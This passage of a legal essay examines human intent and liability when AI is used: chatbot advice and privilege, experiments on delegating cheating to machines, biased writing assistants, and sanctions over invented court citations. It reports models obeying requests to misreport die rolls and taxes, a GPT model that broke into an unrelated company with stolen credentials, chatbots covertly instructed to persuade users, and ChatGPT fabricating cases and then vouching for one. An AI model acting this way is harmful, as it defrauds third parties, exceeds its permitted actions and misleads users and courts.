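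Will's opinion supports the first view, though she doesn't really argue for it. She wrote that Kim consulted the chatbot "to contrive a corporate 'takeover' strategy", which treats the aim as his. She didn't need to ask whether the chatbot had strengthened that aim. This was also a contract case, so the lower civil standard of proof applied. Nobody charged Kim with a crime, and breaking a contract usually isn't a crime.

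The point at which a wish became a firm purpose would matter more in a criminal case, because planning alone is generally not an offence. Under the Model Penal Code, an attempt requires a "substantial step" towards the crime. Asking a chatbot for a scheme would probably not be enough, although the request would be good evidence of the purpose of a later step. A person also cannot conspire with a chatbot alone, because a conspiracy requires an agreement with another person. If the scheme had been a fraud, the messages between Kim and Yoon would therefore have been more legally dangerous to them than anything Kim typed to ChatGPT.

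### When reliance on advice excuses

The law lets people who act on bad legal advice shift the blame to their adviser in only a few situations.

An official statement can excuse someone who relies on it because the state should not tell people that something is allowed and then punish them for doing it. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission told witnesses they could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, and Ohio then prosecuted them for refusing. The US Supreme Court would not uphold convictions for following that advice. The Code's version of this defence excludes both a private lawyer's opinion and a commercial chatbot's answer.

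Advice of counsel, by contrast, helps a defendant show that he lacked a guilty state of mind, mainly where the offence requires wilfulness or an intent to defraud. US courts generally expect him to have consulted a lawyer before acting, disclosed all the important facts, received advice that the conduct was lawful and followed it in good faith. A chatbot has no licence to practise law and has none of a lawyer's professional duties to its user. The user may leave out a fact without knowing that it matters, and the chatbot may not prompt for it.

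Kim would have failed these tests even if ChatGPT had been a lawyer. Its earlier answer was that the earnout would be difficult to cancel, and the strategy it later generated set out tactics without an opinion that they were lawful. A client who keeps asking until he gets a usable answer is not relying on advice in good faith. Even good-faith reliance on a lawyer would not have excused Krafton's breach of contract, because the breach did not depend on intent.

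A chatbot's answer can still give a defendant more limited help, as evidence of what he believed. Suppose a waiter asks whether he must declare his cash tips, and the chatbot wrongly answers no. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that an honest misunderstanding of tax law, even an unreasonable one, can rule out the wilfulness that a criminal tax charge requires. The waiter could use the conversation to show that he sincerely believed he owed nothing. He would still have to pay the tax, and a jury might not believe him if the log showed that six earlier answers had been yes.

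A New York bill introduced in March 2026 would ban chatbots from posing as lawyers and let the people they deceive sue for damages, according to Dhanawade and colleagues. The company behind the chatbot would then bear some of the cost, but the chatbot's answers would still not count as a lawyer's advice.

### Whether the conversation is privileged

People who want legal help from a chatbot often assume that the conversation is private. In US law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made for the purpose of legal advice. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, a federal court in New York ordered a defendant to hand over notes on his legal defence that he had drafted with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic. The defendant, Bradley Heppner, faced securities fraud charges, as Arshad (2026) reports in *What You Tell Your AI Could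 End Up In Court*.

Such notes are vulnerable because a chatbot is not a lawyer, and a user who types his secrets into another company's service may struggle to claim they are confidential. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* similarly warns, based on the Krafton case, that executives' own use of AI tools may not be privileged if it involves no legal advice from counsel.

A Texas court reached the opposite conclusion in a commercial dispute, holding that privilege covered a consultation with ChatGPT. *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?* (גיל, 2026) compares the two rulings. Neither binds the other court, so for now a user's protection may depend on where the case is heard and the type of case.

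Another US rule, on work product, may suit chatbots better. It protects material prepared for a lawsuit, and in federal civil cases that includes documents a party prepares without a lawyer. A woman suing her landlord could argue that her chatbot drafts are no different from notes on a pad. A court can still order disclosure of some material if the other side badly needs it and cannot reasonably get the equivalent elsewhere. Kim would have had trouble using this rule to protect the takeover strategy, because most of it concerned running a business dispute rather than preparing for a trial.

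Privilege would not have protected a plan to commit fraud either, even if Kim had made it with a human lawyer, because it doesn't cover advice sought to further a crime or fraud. Deleting the conversation is also risky, because courts can penalise people who destroy evidence, sometimes by assuming that the evidence would have hurt their case. Dhanawade and colleagues thought Kim's deletions might feature prominently in the second phase.

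A defendant who relies on a lawyer's advice as a defense usually has to give up privilege over it, because the other side must be able to test what he asked and was told. The waiter with the undeclared tips would likewise have to choose between trying to keep his chatbot conversation private and using it to prove his honest mistake. If he used it, he could not show the jury the one reassuring answer and withhold the six before it.

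## Experiments on telling a machine to cheat

Krafton's chief executive had ChatGPT's plan in writing before he acted on it, but people can also give a program a goal and take the proceeds without ever looking at its method. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when they don't have to spell the cheating out, in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. According to a summary of the same name from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, they ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants.

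### Four ways to report a die roll

The researchers used a standard test of honesty. A participant sees a die roll on a screen, reports the result and earns one cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. The sums are tiny, but earlier research found that people who cheat at this task are also more likely to dodge fares and deceive customers.

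In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three instructed a machine to report for them.

| Method | What the participant did | What counted as full cheating | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Entered each result | Entering a 6 every time | About 95% |
| Rules | Chose the number the machine should report for each face of the die | Choosing 6 for every face | About 75% |
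| Training data | Picked one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from: honest, sometimes inflated or always 6 | Picking the set that was always 6 | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | Choosing "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Anything between honesty and full cheating counted as partial cheating. This scoring is harsh on people who used the dial, because only one of its seven positions counted as honest. Someone who disliked extremes and stopped one notch short of "maximize accuracy" was counted as a partial cheat. But the result held when the researchers changed the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", and again when they compared the reported numbers instead of the categories. The Max Planck Institute also reports that between a third and a half of the people with the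 dial cheated as much as they could, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

The researchers had expected people to cheat more when they instructed the machine through training data or the dial, but not through rules, because a person who tells a machine to turn a 1 into a 6 has stated the lie in full. They argue that people like to think of themselves as honest, and that vague instructions make this easier to do while cheating. They also asked participants about guilt and similar feelings but found no clear pattern, so the experiments show that the method of instruction matters, but not why.

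Study 2 repeated the test with 801 people and let those in the machine groups report for themselves if they preferred. About half used the machine, whichever kind of instruction it took, although the researchers had predicted that the vaguer methods would attract more people. Those who used it were about as dishonest as in Study 1. People took advantage of a vague instruction when they had one, but there is no sign that they sought it out.

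### Instructions in plain language

In Study 3, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, one set for a human and one for a chatbot. By their own account, they asked for some cheating in about a quarter of these instructions. They did not request significantly more cheating from the chatbot than from the human.

The researchers then passed the instructions to 975 other people and to GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Although the people could earn a bonus by doing what the writer wanted, they carried out only 42% of the requests for full cheating, such as "please cheat for the maximum", while GPT-4 carried out 93%. To check whether the wording explained the gap, the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other, and the gap remained.

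A further study used a tax return instead of a die. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of whatever they declared went to the Red Cross. Their instructions to human and machine agents differed slightly, asking the human to declare 85.0% of their income on average and the machine 82.9%. When told to declare nothing, human agents obeyed 26% of the time and GPT-4 obeyed 61% of the time. Each declared the full income in 35% of cases, but many human agents declared part of it, which GPT-4 rarely did.

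Köbis and colleagues tested three more models on the die task: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. All three usually cheated on request, even when given a general reminder about fairness and integrity. They mostly stopped only when the researchers added an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of the user's message. These models date from 2024 and GPT-4 from 2023, so their rates of obedience are out of date. The findings about the dial are less dated because Studies 1 and 2 used simple programs, not language models, and measured what people asked for.

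More recent systems can do far more damage when given a vague goal. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes an incident in which an operator switched off a GPT model's safety controls and told it only to score well on a security test. Over four and a half days and about 17,600 actions, the model used stolen credentials to break into an unrelated company, although the operator had not told it to attack anyone.

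### Is a dial set to profit a guilty mind?

Nobody would prosecute a participant over 25 cents, but people could give the same instructions about larger sums. Suppose a saleswoman's employer pays her for every mile she drives on business, and she has a program file her claims. Under the Model Penal Code, she commits theft by deception if she obtains money by purposely creating a false impression.

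If she writes a rule telling the program to claim 40 miles for every 20-mile trip, she has purpose, even though the program fills in the form. She would also have purpose if she trained it on a colleague's claims and could see that he always doubled his mileage. She could hardly say she didn't know what it would learn. When Köbis and colleagues showed their three sets of examples to a separate group, most people correctly predicted how a machine trained on each set would behave.

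The dial may be less innocent than it looks in this case. The miles the saleswoman drove are already fixed, just as the die rolls were, so false claims are the only way to get more money. If she understands this and chooses "maximize profit", she intends the false claims as the means to the money. Hilbert cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe for the principle that people intend the means they choose as well as the end. At the very least, the saleswoman knows that false claims are practically certain. She doesn't know which trips the program will inflate. The participants didn't know which rolls would be changed either, because their program altered rolls at random until it reached a target total. But fraud does not depend on which trips she lied about. Choosing a middle setting would be requesting a smaller fraud.

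Her best defence would be that she expected the program to find genuine trips she had forgotten to claim. If she believed that, she made a mistake of fact and did not purposely deceive anyone. If she thought it might also invent trips and went ahead anyway, she was probably reckless. Recklessness is not enough for theft by deception, although it is for some other offences.

Wilful blindness could help the prosecution where an offence requires knowledge. Under the US Supreme Court's two-part test in *Global-Tech*, the prosecution would have to show that the saleswoman strongly suspected false claims and took deliberate steps to avoid finding out. The Court rejected a looser standard of "deliberate indifference to a known risk" (Arner, 2011, *A Summary of the Supreme Court's Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A*). A saleswoman who turns off the monthly summary because she suspects what it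 contains has taken a deliberate step, whereas one who never gets round to opening her filed claims may be merely indifferent.

A prosecutor could argue that choosing the dial was such a step. In *Global-Tech*, the Court saw no reason to hide the copied fryer from the lawyer except to create plausible deniability, and Köbis and colleagues use the same phrase for what vague instructions offer. However, their participants did not choose between a dial and a set of rules, so the experiments cannot show that a person who picks a dial wants deniability. The prosecutor would need other evidence, such as proof that the saleswoman started with the rules, reached the box where she had to type a false number, and then switched to the dial.

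The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) suggests that the *Global-Tech* test could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. The Model Penal Code's test is easier for prosecutors to meet because it doesn't require deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth. Under either test, wilful blindness can establish only knowledge, and theft by deception requires purpose, so wilful blindness alone would not convict her of it.

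### The machine as an innocent agent

The saleswoman didn't submit the false claims herself. If she had tricked an office junior into doing it, he would be an innocent agent and she would be guilty of the crime. Some legal scholars apply the same reasoning to AI systems.

The statute of the International Criminal Court covers people who commit a crime "through another person", even if that other person is not criminally responsible. In *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, Coco (2026) discusses applying this rule to AI systems but prefers the simpler view that the user commits the crime directly, as if pulling a trigger. His reason is that an AI system is not a person being used like an instrument. In his words, "it *is* an instrument". Coco accepts that the choice has little practical effect, because the user is a perpetrator either way.

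The distinction can matter more when the agent refuses. If the saleswoman asks a colleague to file a false claim and he says no, she may be guilty of solicitation, which under the Model Penal Code means asking another person to commit a crime. She can't solicit a program, but she could still be guilty of an attempt, because telling the program to file the claim is the last thing she needs to do. The Code lists asking an innocent agent to carry out part of a crime as an example of a step that can amount to an attempt. Her guilt is therefore much the same whether or not the agent obeys, but her employer's loss depends on it. Human agents turned down more than half of the requests for full cheating in the die task, and an employer loses that protection when the agent is an obedient machine.

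### Looking to the programmer's state of mind

A court may also have to decide whose knowledge counts when nobody was watching the program at the crucial moment. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a civil dispute over cryptocurrency.

Quoine ran a trading platform, and B2C2 traded on it with software written almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. Boonen had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, in case the platform had too few orders for the software to calculate a normal price. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which could no longer read prices elsewhere. Few orders remained on the platform. The platform then wrongly calculated that two customers could not cover their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which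 was Boonen's fallback. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market rate.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers were mistaken about the price and that B2C2 knew, or should have known, that nobody would pay so much on purpose. It asked the court to imagine the two sides meeting on a trading floor just before the deal.

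The majority called that exercise artificial, because the parties had agreed to let their programs trade without a last look. They asked instead whether Boonen had programmed the price to take advantage of a buyer's mistake, when he knew or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it. They found that he had not. He had included the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he thought a sale at that price was unlikely. Quoine lost on the contract claim.

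The judges also held that Boonen's knowledge at any time from the programming until the contract was relevant. If he had learned of the fault before the trades and left his software running to profit from it, that knowledge would have counted against him. Foreseeing the type of mistake would have been enough, even if he hadn't foreseen the exact one. A criminal court could reason the same way about the saleswoman. If she sets the dial innocently in January but notices in February that the program is inventing trips and leaves it on, she can't rely on what she believed in January.

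The ruling best fits software that follows written rules. Boonen's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the court could trace each result to something he had chosen. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* points out that systems trained by machine learning may give different outputs for the same input. A one-sentence instruction to such a system is therefore weaker evidence of what the user expected. The programmer and the user are also often different people. For example, the AI company employee who helped train a model years ago knew nothing about the saleswoman's mileage.

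### How people divide the blame

Jurors may have their own ideas about who caused the harm. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States to read short stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. Readers rated from 0 to 100 how much the user and the AI had each caused the losses and how much each was to blame. They also rated how far each could have foreseen the outcome, and how likely it would have been without each of them.

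In one experiment, about 160 people read one of three versions. These are the average ratings.

| What happened | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

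The user's blame rating fell from 87 to 50 when the instructions left out the method, though a rating of 50 is not equivalent to a guilty verdict. This drop may not apply to everyone who gives vague instructions, because the user in the second story asked for something harmless and may not have known that the AI would break the law. Participants with the profit dial, by contrast, had no honest way to earn more. None of the stories involved a user who expected a crime and avoided mentioning it, so the ratings don't show how a jury would treat such a user. Oddly, users in the third story received nearly as much blame as those in the second, although they had not set the goal.

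In another experiment, the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. When the AI asked only for money and the human chose to hack, blame for the human averaged about 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice. People seem to hold a human more responsible than a machine for the same decision.

How a lawyer describes the technology could also affect the result. Carro and Lagnado rewrote the second story so that a language model planned the hacking and a separate tool carried it out. The user did the same thing in both versions, but the user's average blame rating fell from 50 to 28. Adding a developer who had skipped the safety tests also lowered the user's ratings. A defence lawyer might therefore want to show the jury a detailed diagram of the software. The judge would have to remind jurors that the number of components does not affect what the user intended.

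### Whether a vague instruction carries enough intent

Hilbert argues that responsibility should follow intention through the whole chain of people who shape an AI system, including those who choose what it should optimise, select its training data, decide where to deploy it, type the instructions and watch for harm. Each person's responsibility depends on how specific their intention was and how far they could foresee the result. Hilbert compares this to making dice. A manufacturer who makes a die that can land only one way intends the result. One who makes a fair die chooses only the odds, but may still be reckless or negligent about a rare, dangerous run of numbers. On this approach, the saleswoman who writes a false rule is like the maker of the die that lands only one way, while the one who turns the dial to profit is like someone who loads a die.

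Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, give the example of a user who asks an AI system for a comprehensive report on market trends. To produce it, the system creates other AI agents, which copy vast quantities of copyrighted material. Mukherjee and Chang argue that such a general instruction is not evidence that the user knew about any particular copying or was wilfully blind to it. The user may also have been unable to supervise the agents.

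Hilbert argues that nobody needs to have intended the specific output, as long as their decisions made that kind of harm a foreseeable risk. This works well in a civil claim for negligence, but much less well for a crime that requires purpose or knowledge, where foreseeability alone is not enough. Coco describes the same difficulty with some of the gravest crimes. If a general sends an autonomous weapon into a city, knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before, and it destroys a school, the general's recklessness might not be enough for the International Criminal Court, which normally requires intent and knowledge. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, accepted recklessness for the war crime of attacking civilians.

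Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine an AI system, including the goals it pursued, the consequences it could predict and its safety measures, as evidence of the human choices behind it. This evidence should help in cases against developers and the companies that deploy their systems, but it will usually reveal less about a user who typed one sentence and chose none of those features.

It is better to judge the user's intent by asking what lawful way of reaching the goal she had in mind. Asking for a market report shows no wish to infringe copyright, because there are many honest ways to write one, but a user who asks to be paid for miles nobody drove can't have had an honest way in mind. The answer can also change as the user learns how the system works. If the market report arrives full of pages from a journal she knows she never paid for, and she orders another the next week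 in the same words, she can no longer say she expected the system to stay within the law.

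## Writing assistants, shifted opinions and invented court citations

A person who uses a writing assistant can read every word before she puts her name to it, whereas people who set a machine to maximise profit may never see how it does so. Her responsibility can still be complicated, because the assistant's suggestions may already have changed what she thinks, or she may sign the text without checking whether it is true.

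### Autocomplete and the writer's opinion

Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, reported two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote short essays on disputed questions, including whether schools should use standardised tests, the death penalty should be illegal and felons should vote. Some wrote alone, while others had an autocomplete tool that the researchers had set to favour one side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes how one participant typed "In my view," and the tool finished the sentence with an argument that the death penalty violates the US Constitution.

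Afterwards the participants rated their views on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who had used the biased tool were almost half a point closer to its side than those who had not. Views shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. Yet about three-quarters of the tool's users called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. The effect held across topics and political leanings, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

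Another group read similar suggestions as ordinary text, without an assistant, and their opinions shifted less, so reading the arguments can't explain the whole effect. In an earlier preprint, the researchers attributed part of it to people working the biased views into their own writing. In the published abstract, they are more cautious and conclude only that having the information more readily in mind does not fully explain the shift. Their caution seems right, since the opinions of people who rejected every suggestion shifted too.

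The researchers also tried telling people about the bias before or after they wrote. Neither helped, and a disclaimer like the one under ChatGPT's answers didn't help either. Sterling Williams-Ceci, quoted in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, said this surprised the team because warnings and debriefings can protect people against ordinary misinformation.

In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues studied how the influence might work. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated assistant, showing each a replay of the session, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions usually appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before writers had worked out what they wanted to say. Writers then spent their effort judging the suggestion instead of thinking of their own points. Topics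 in the suggestions were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted. This may explain how someone can reject every suggestion and still be influenced. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

A much longer attempt at hidden persuasion had very little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform and had registered voters from three US states use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The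 other two groups used an ordinary chatbot over the same period, and one of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden argument moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, which is small enough to be chance, and the open conversation moved it by about 21.

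The hidden campaign failed partly because basic income seldom came up. Two in five people in that group never saw it mentioned, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the platform to encourage discussion of it. Those who did see a mention typically got a passing remark. Sentences about basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open campaign. Even for people who received the argument, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations. Participants also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

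This contradicts the autocomplete experiments less than it seems to. Participants in those experiments were already writing about the disputed question, and the suggestions appeared mid-sentence. Their opinions shifted by almost half a point, close to the 0.49 points that one open conversation produced on Velez and colleagues' five-point scale, though the topics and people were different. In a side test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present it favourably. Opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion seems to work better when the user is already thinking about the subject, as anyone drafting a letter or statement about it is.

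### Whose opinion is it?

Suppose a school governor writes to her local newspaper about standardised tests. She starts out undecided, accepts two suggestions from a biased assistant and finishes mildly opposed to the tests. She believes what her letter says and can give reasons for it. Most people could say the same, and little more, about opinions they picked up from a friend or a columnist. However, the governor doesn't know that her assistant is biased, whereas readers usually know which way a columnist leans.

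One test of whether the opinion is hers is whether she would keep it after learning where it came from. Some philosophers apply this test to desires caused by brain stimulation. When participants in the autocomplete study heard about the bias after writing, their opinions did not shift back. The experiment can't show whether they had considered the arguments and agreed with them or whether the influence outlasted the explanation.

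A court does not need to settle this to hold the governor responsible for the letter, because she read it, agreed with it and sent it. If it libels the head teacher, the governor cannot defend herself by saying that the assistant suggested the sentence.

The origin of a belief matters more when she signs a statement of fact. Suppose she saw a van hit a cyclist. She types "The van was going" into her witness statement, the assistant adds "too fast to stop", and she accepts the words and comes to remember the accident that way. She is not guilty of perjury under the *Model Penal Code*, which requires that a witness does not believe her statement. But her evidence is worth much less than it appears, because the claim about the van's speed came from the assistant rather than from what she saw. England's business courts already ask for witness statements in the witness's own words, where practicable,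 and warn that preparing a statement can alter a memory. The document's editing history might show when the phrase appeared. The experiments tested opinions, not memories of events, so it remains a guess that autocomplete would affect a witness in the same way.

### What a signature adopts

Contract law often treats a signature as agreement even when the signer has read nothing. In *L'Estrange v F Graucob Ltd* (1934), a café owner signed an order for a cigarette machine without reading the small print, which excluded the seller's liability if the machine did not work. It jammed within days. The English court held her to the clause because, without fraud or misrepresentation, it made no difference whether she had read it. A shopkeeper who signs a supply contract that his own chatbot drafted is in the same position, and the supplier cannot know which clauses he skipped.

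English law lets a signer escape a document that was fundamentally different from the one he thought he was signing, but the courts keep this defence, called *non est factum* ("it is not my deed"), narrow. In *Saunders v Anglia Building Society* (1970), a 78-year-old widow with broken glasses signed what she thought was a gift of her house to her nephew. It was a sale to his associate, who mortgaged the house and failed to repay the loan. The House of Lords held her to the document because she had meant to part with the house in any case. The Lords also said that a signer must not have been careless, which rules out most people who could have read a chatbot's draft but did not. A blind man whose phone read a loan guarantee aloud to him as a character reference would have a better chance.

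The rule is stricter for wills. A testator, the person making the will, must know and approve its contents, and her signature is only evidence that she did. Courts normally presume knowledge and approval if she had capacity and signed properly, but they examine the evidence more closely in suspicious circumstances, such as when the person who inherits drafted the will. In *Gill v Woodall* (2010), a woman's will left her farm to an animal charity and nothing to her daughter. Although a solicitor had read the will to her before she signed it, the Court of Appeal refused to uphold it because she had probably not taken in what she heard, due to her severe anxiety.

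The two rules protect different people. A supplier has relied on the shopkeeper's signature and would lose out if he could disown clauses he never read. Nobody has given anything in return for a legacy, and the testator is no longer there to explain what she meant. So if a chatbot adds a gift to a charity she never mentioned, and she signs without noticing, a court could leave those words out of the will. A court in England can also correct a will that fails to carry out her intentions because of a clerical error or a "failure to understand" her instructions. Parliament wrote those words in 1982 with human drafters in mind, so a judge would have to decide whether a program that changed "my sister's children" to "my sister" had failed to understand her instructions.

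A lawyer who signs a court document also certifies, under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, that its contents have proper support, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer who signs without checking has broken that promise, no matter who or what wrote the text.

### Invented witnesses in New Mexico

On 9 September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court held a lawyer, Stephen Aarons, in contempt over a brief he had filed for Oscar Sandoval, who was appealing against his conviction for murdering the mother of his children. Aarons had given ChatGPT a computer-generated trial transcript and other papers, expecting "a bulletproof summary", according to KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*. The brief cited testimony from four people who did not exist, two of them police officers. Bot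 Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) adds that it attributed false testimony to real witnesses. In one passage a man said that Sandoval had threatened him, so the appeal included invented evidence against Aarons's own client.

Aarons admitted that he had verified neither the facts nor the law before signing. He said he had not understood how much AI could "hallucinate", or confidently invent things. The justices found this hard to accept, and one remarked that even a 13-year-old nephew knew about hallucinations. Whether Aarons was reckless or only negligent depends on whether he was aware of the danger. The court did not have to decide this because it punished him for failing to verify the brief. Neither report mentions a finding that he knew the testimony was false.

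The justices fined Aarons $5,000, referred him to the disciplinary board and barred him from appearing before them until the board finishes with his case. They also struck the briefs and gave Sandoval a public defender. Aarons had told Sandoval nothing about the false statements or the contempt proceedings, and the court said he showed "a lack of remorse and a lack of concern for his client". The order is nonprecedential, so it does not settle what contempt requires in later cases.

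### Bad faith in New York and knowledge in London

The first case of this kind to become widely known, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), set a higher standard. A New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a claim against an airline, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, which cited seven cases that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers said they could not find the cases, the two men stood by the brief. After the judge demanded copies, they filed supposed extracts from the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up.

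Judge Castel had raised the matter himself, and by then the lawyers could no longer withdraw the brief, so under the case law in that part of the United States he had to find subjective bad faith, not just careless research, to sanction them. LoDuca had read none of the cases and had lied to the court about a holiday to explain a request for more time. Schwartz said he had believed that ChatGPT could not invent a case. But he had failed to find one of the cases himself, and the judge concluded that he knew it very probably did not exist and consciously avoided confirming this, which is the same reasoning as wilful blindness.

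Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it had answered that it was. Like the reassurance from the carer's second app, that answer could have ruled out knowledge if he had sincerely believed it. But it was a poor check, because the same program had produced the citation, and any legal database would have shown him within a minute that the case did not exist. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He indicated that the outcome would have been very different if they had owned up when the airline first objected.

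In England, *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025) dealt with two cases together. In the first, a junior barrister cited five non-existent cases in a homelessness claim. She denied using AI to write the document and said the citations came from her own collection of cases. The High Court said that either she had deliberately put in fake cases, or she had used AI and her sworn denial was untrue. Either would be contempt, so the court said the threshold for contempt proceedings against her was met. It decided not to bring them, partly because she was so junior and there were questions about her training and supervision, but it referred her to her regulator. An earlier judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the other side's costs.

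The solicitor in the second case had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI. Eighteen of the 45 cases they cited did not exist, and one of the invented cases carried the name of the judge dealing with the claim. The court harshly criticised the solicitor for failing to check the citations. He had not met the threshold for contempt because he did not realise they were false, but the court also referred him to his regulator. On these facts, Aarons might have avoided a contempt finding in London, though not professional discipline.

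### The appeal rulings of 2026

US federal appeals courts took up the question repeatedly in 2026.

| Case | What was wrong | How the lawyer responded | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines* (Tenth Circuit, February) | Several non-existent cases | Admitted using AI | $1,000 and a referral to disciplinary authorities |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit, February) | 16 false quotations and 5 other serious errors | Gave evasive answers about AI | $2,500 |
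| *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Sixth Circuit, March) | More than two dozen fake citations and misstatements | Refused to explain and called the court's order void | $15,000 for each of two lawyers, plus double costs and the other side's legal fees |
| *Dec v. Mullin* (Seventh Circuit, March) | Two non-existent cases and a false quotation | Denied using AI, then admitted copying from another brief, and apologised | A reprimand |
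| *United States v. Farris* (Sixth Circuit, April) | Invented quotations and misstated precedents | Admitted using AI | Removal from the case, loss of his fee and a disciplinary referral |

None of these courts required proof that the lawyer knew a citation was false. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) treated the failure to check as conduct unbecoming a lawyer. She accepted that Heather Hersh, who signed the brief, may have learned of the errors only when the court pointed them out. But she wrote that if ignorance of the risks had ever been an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so". Elrod would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if Hersh had been frank. Hersh had blamed the errors on publicly available summaries of the cases, but the court searched for those summaries and could not find them.

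Bush (2026), in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, explained the mental states most fully. Under the rule on frivolous appeals, the court can order lawyers to pay costs and fees for an honest mistake. To fine them as well, it must use its inherent power over its own proceedings, which requires bad faith. Bush divided bad faith into three parts: the case must lack merit, the lawyer must have known or should have known this, and he must have had an improper purpose.

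The second part is a test of negligence, so the third has to separate the dishonest lawyer from the foolish one. Bush found an improper purpose because the lawyers had tried to force a result that the law did not allow. That could describe almost anyone who files invented cases, including someone who believes they are real. The lawyers' refusal to say how the citations had got there was stronger evidence. As in *Mata*, the judges learned more about the lawyers' state of mind from what they did after the court challenged them than from the brief.

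*When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions* (Bobb, 2026) compares *Farris* with *Dec* and finds that neither court required bad faith to impose sanctions, though intent and harm affected the penalty. The errors in *Dec* were in a routine passage and did not change the result. In *Farris*, they delayed a criminal appeal by a man who could not afford his own lawyer, and the court called the conduct inexcusable regardless of the lawyer's intent. The extent of the fabrication also matters. In a later Seventh Circuit case, *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, about half the cited cases did not exist or carried the wrong court's name (Illinois Lawyer Now, *Seventh Circuit sanctions attorney for filing brief with AI hallucinations*, 2026). That lawyer had to pay $5,000 (Sawicki, *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse*, 2026).

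The way a lawyer phrases a request can make invented citations more likely. Bush quotes a warning that they are most common where little or no real authority supports the point. A lawyer reprimanded by the Arkansas Supreme Court had asked Microsoft's Copilot, "can you provide case law to support this argument". That wording implies that such cases exist. It doesn't show that she expected false ones, but a careful lawyer who had asked this way would be more suspicious of the answer.

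The Fifth Circuit considered a special rule on AI in 2024 and decided that the existing duties were enough. The Tenth Circuit has now adopted one. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that from the start of 2027, everyone who files a document there must certify that a human has verified all its citations and quotations. Penalties range from fines to dismissal of the appeal. This could make a guilty mind much easier to prove. A lawyer may honestly believe that an invented case exists, but if he signs the certificate without looking the case up, he can hardly fail to know that his statement is false.

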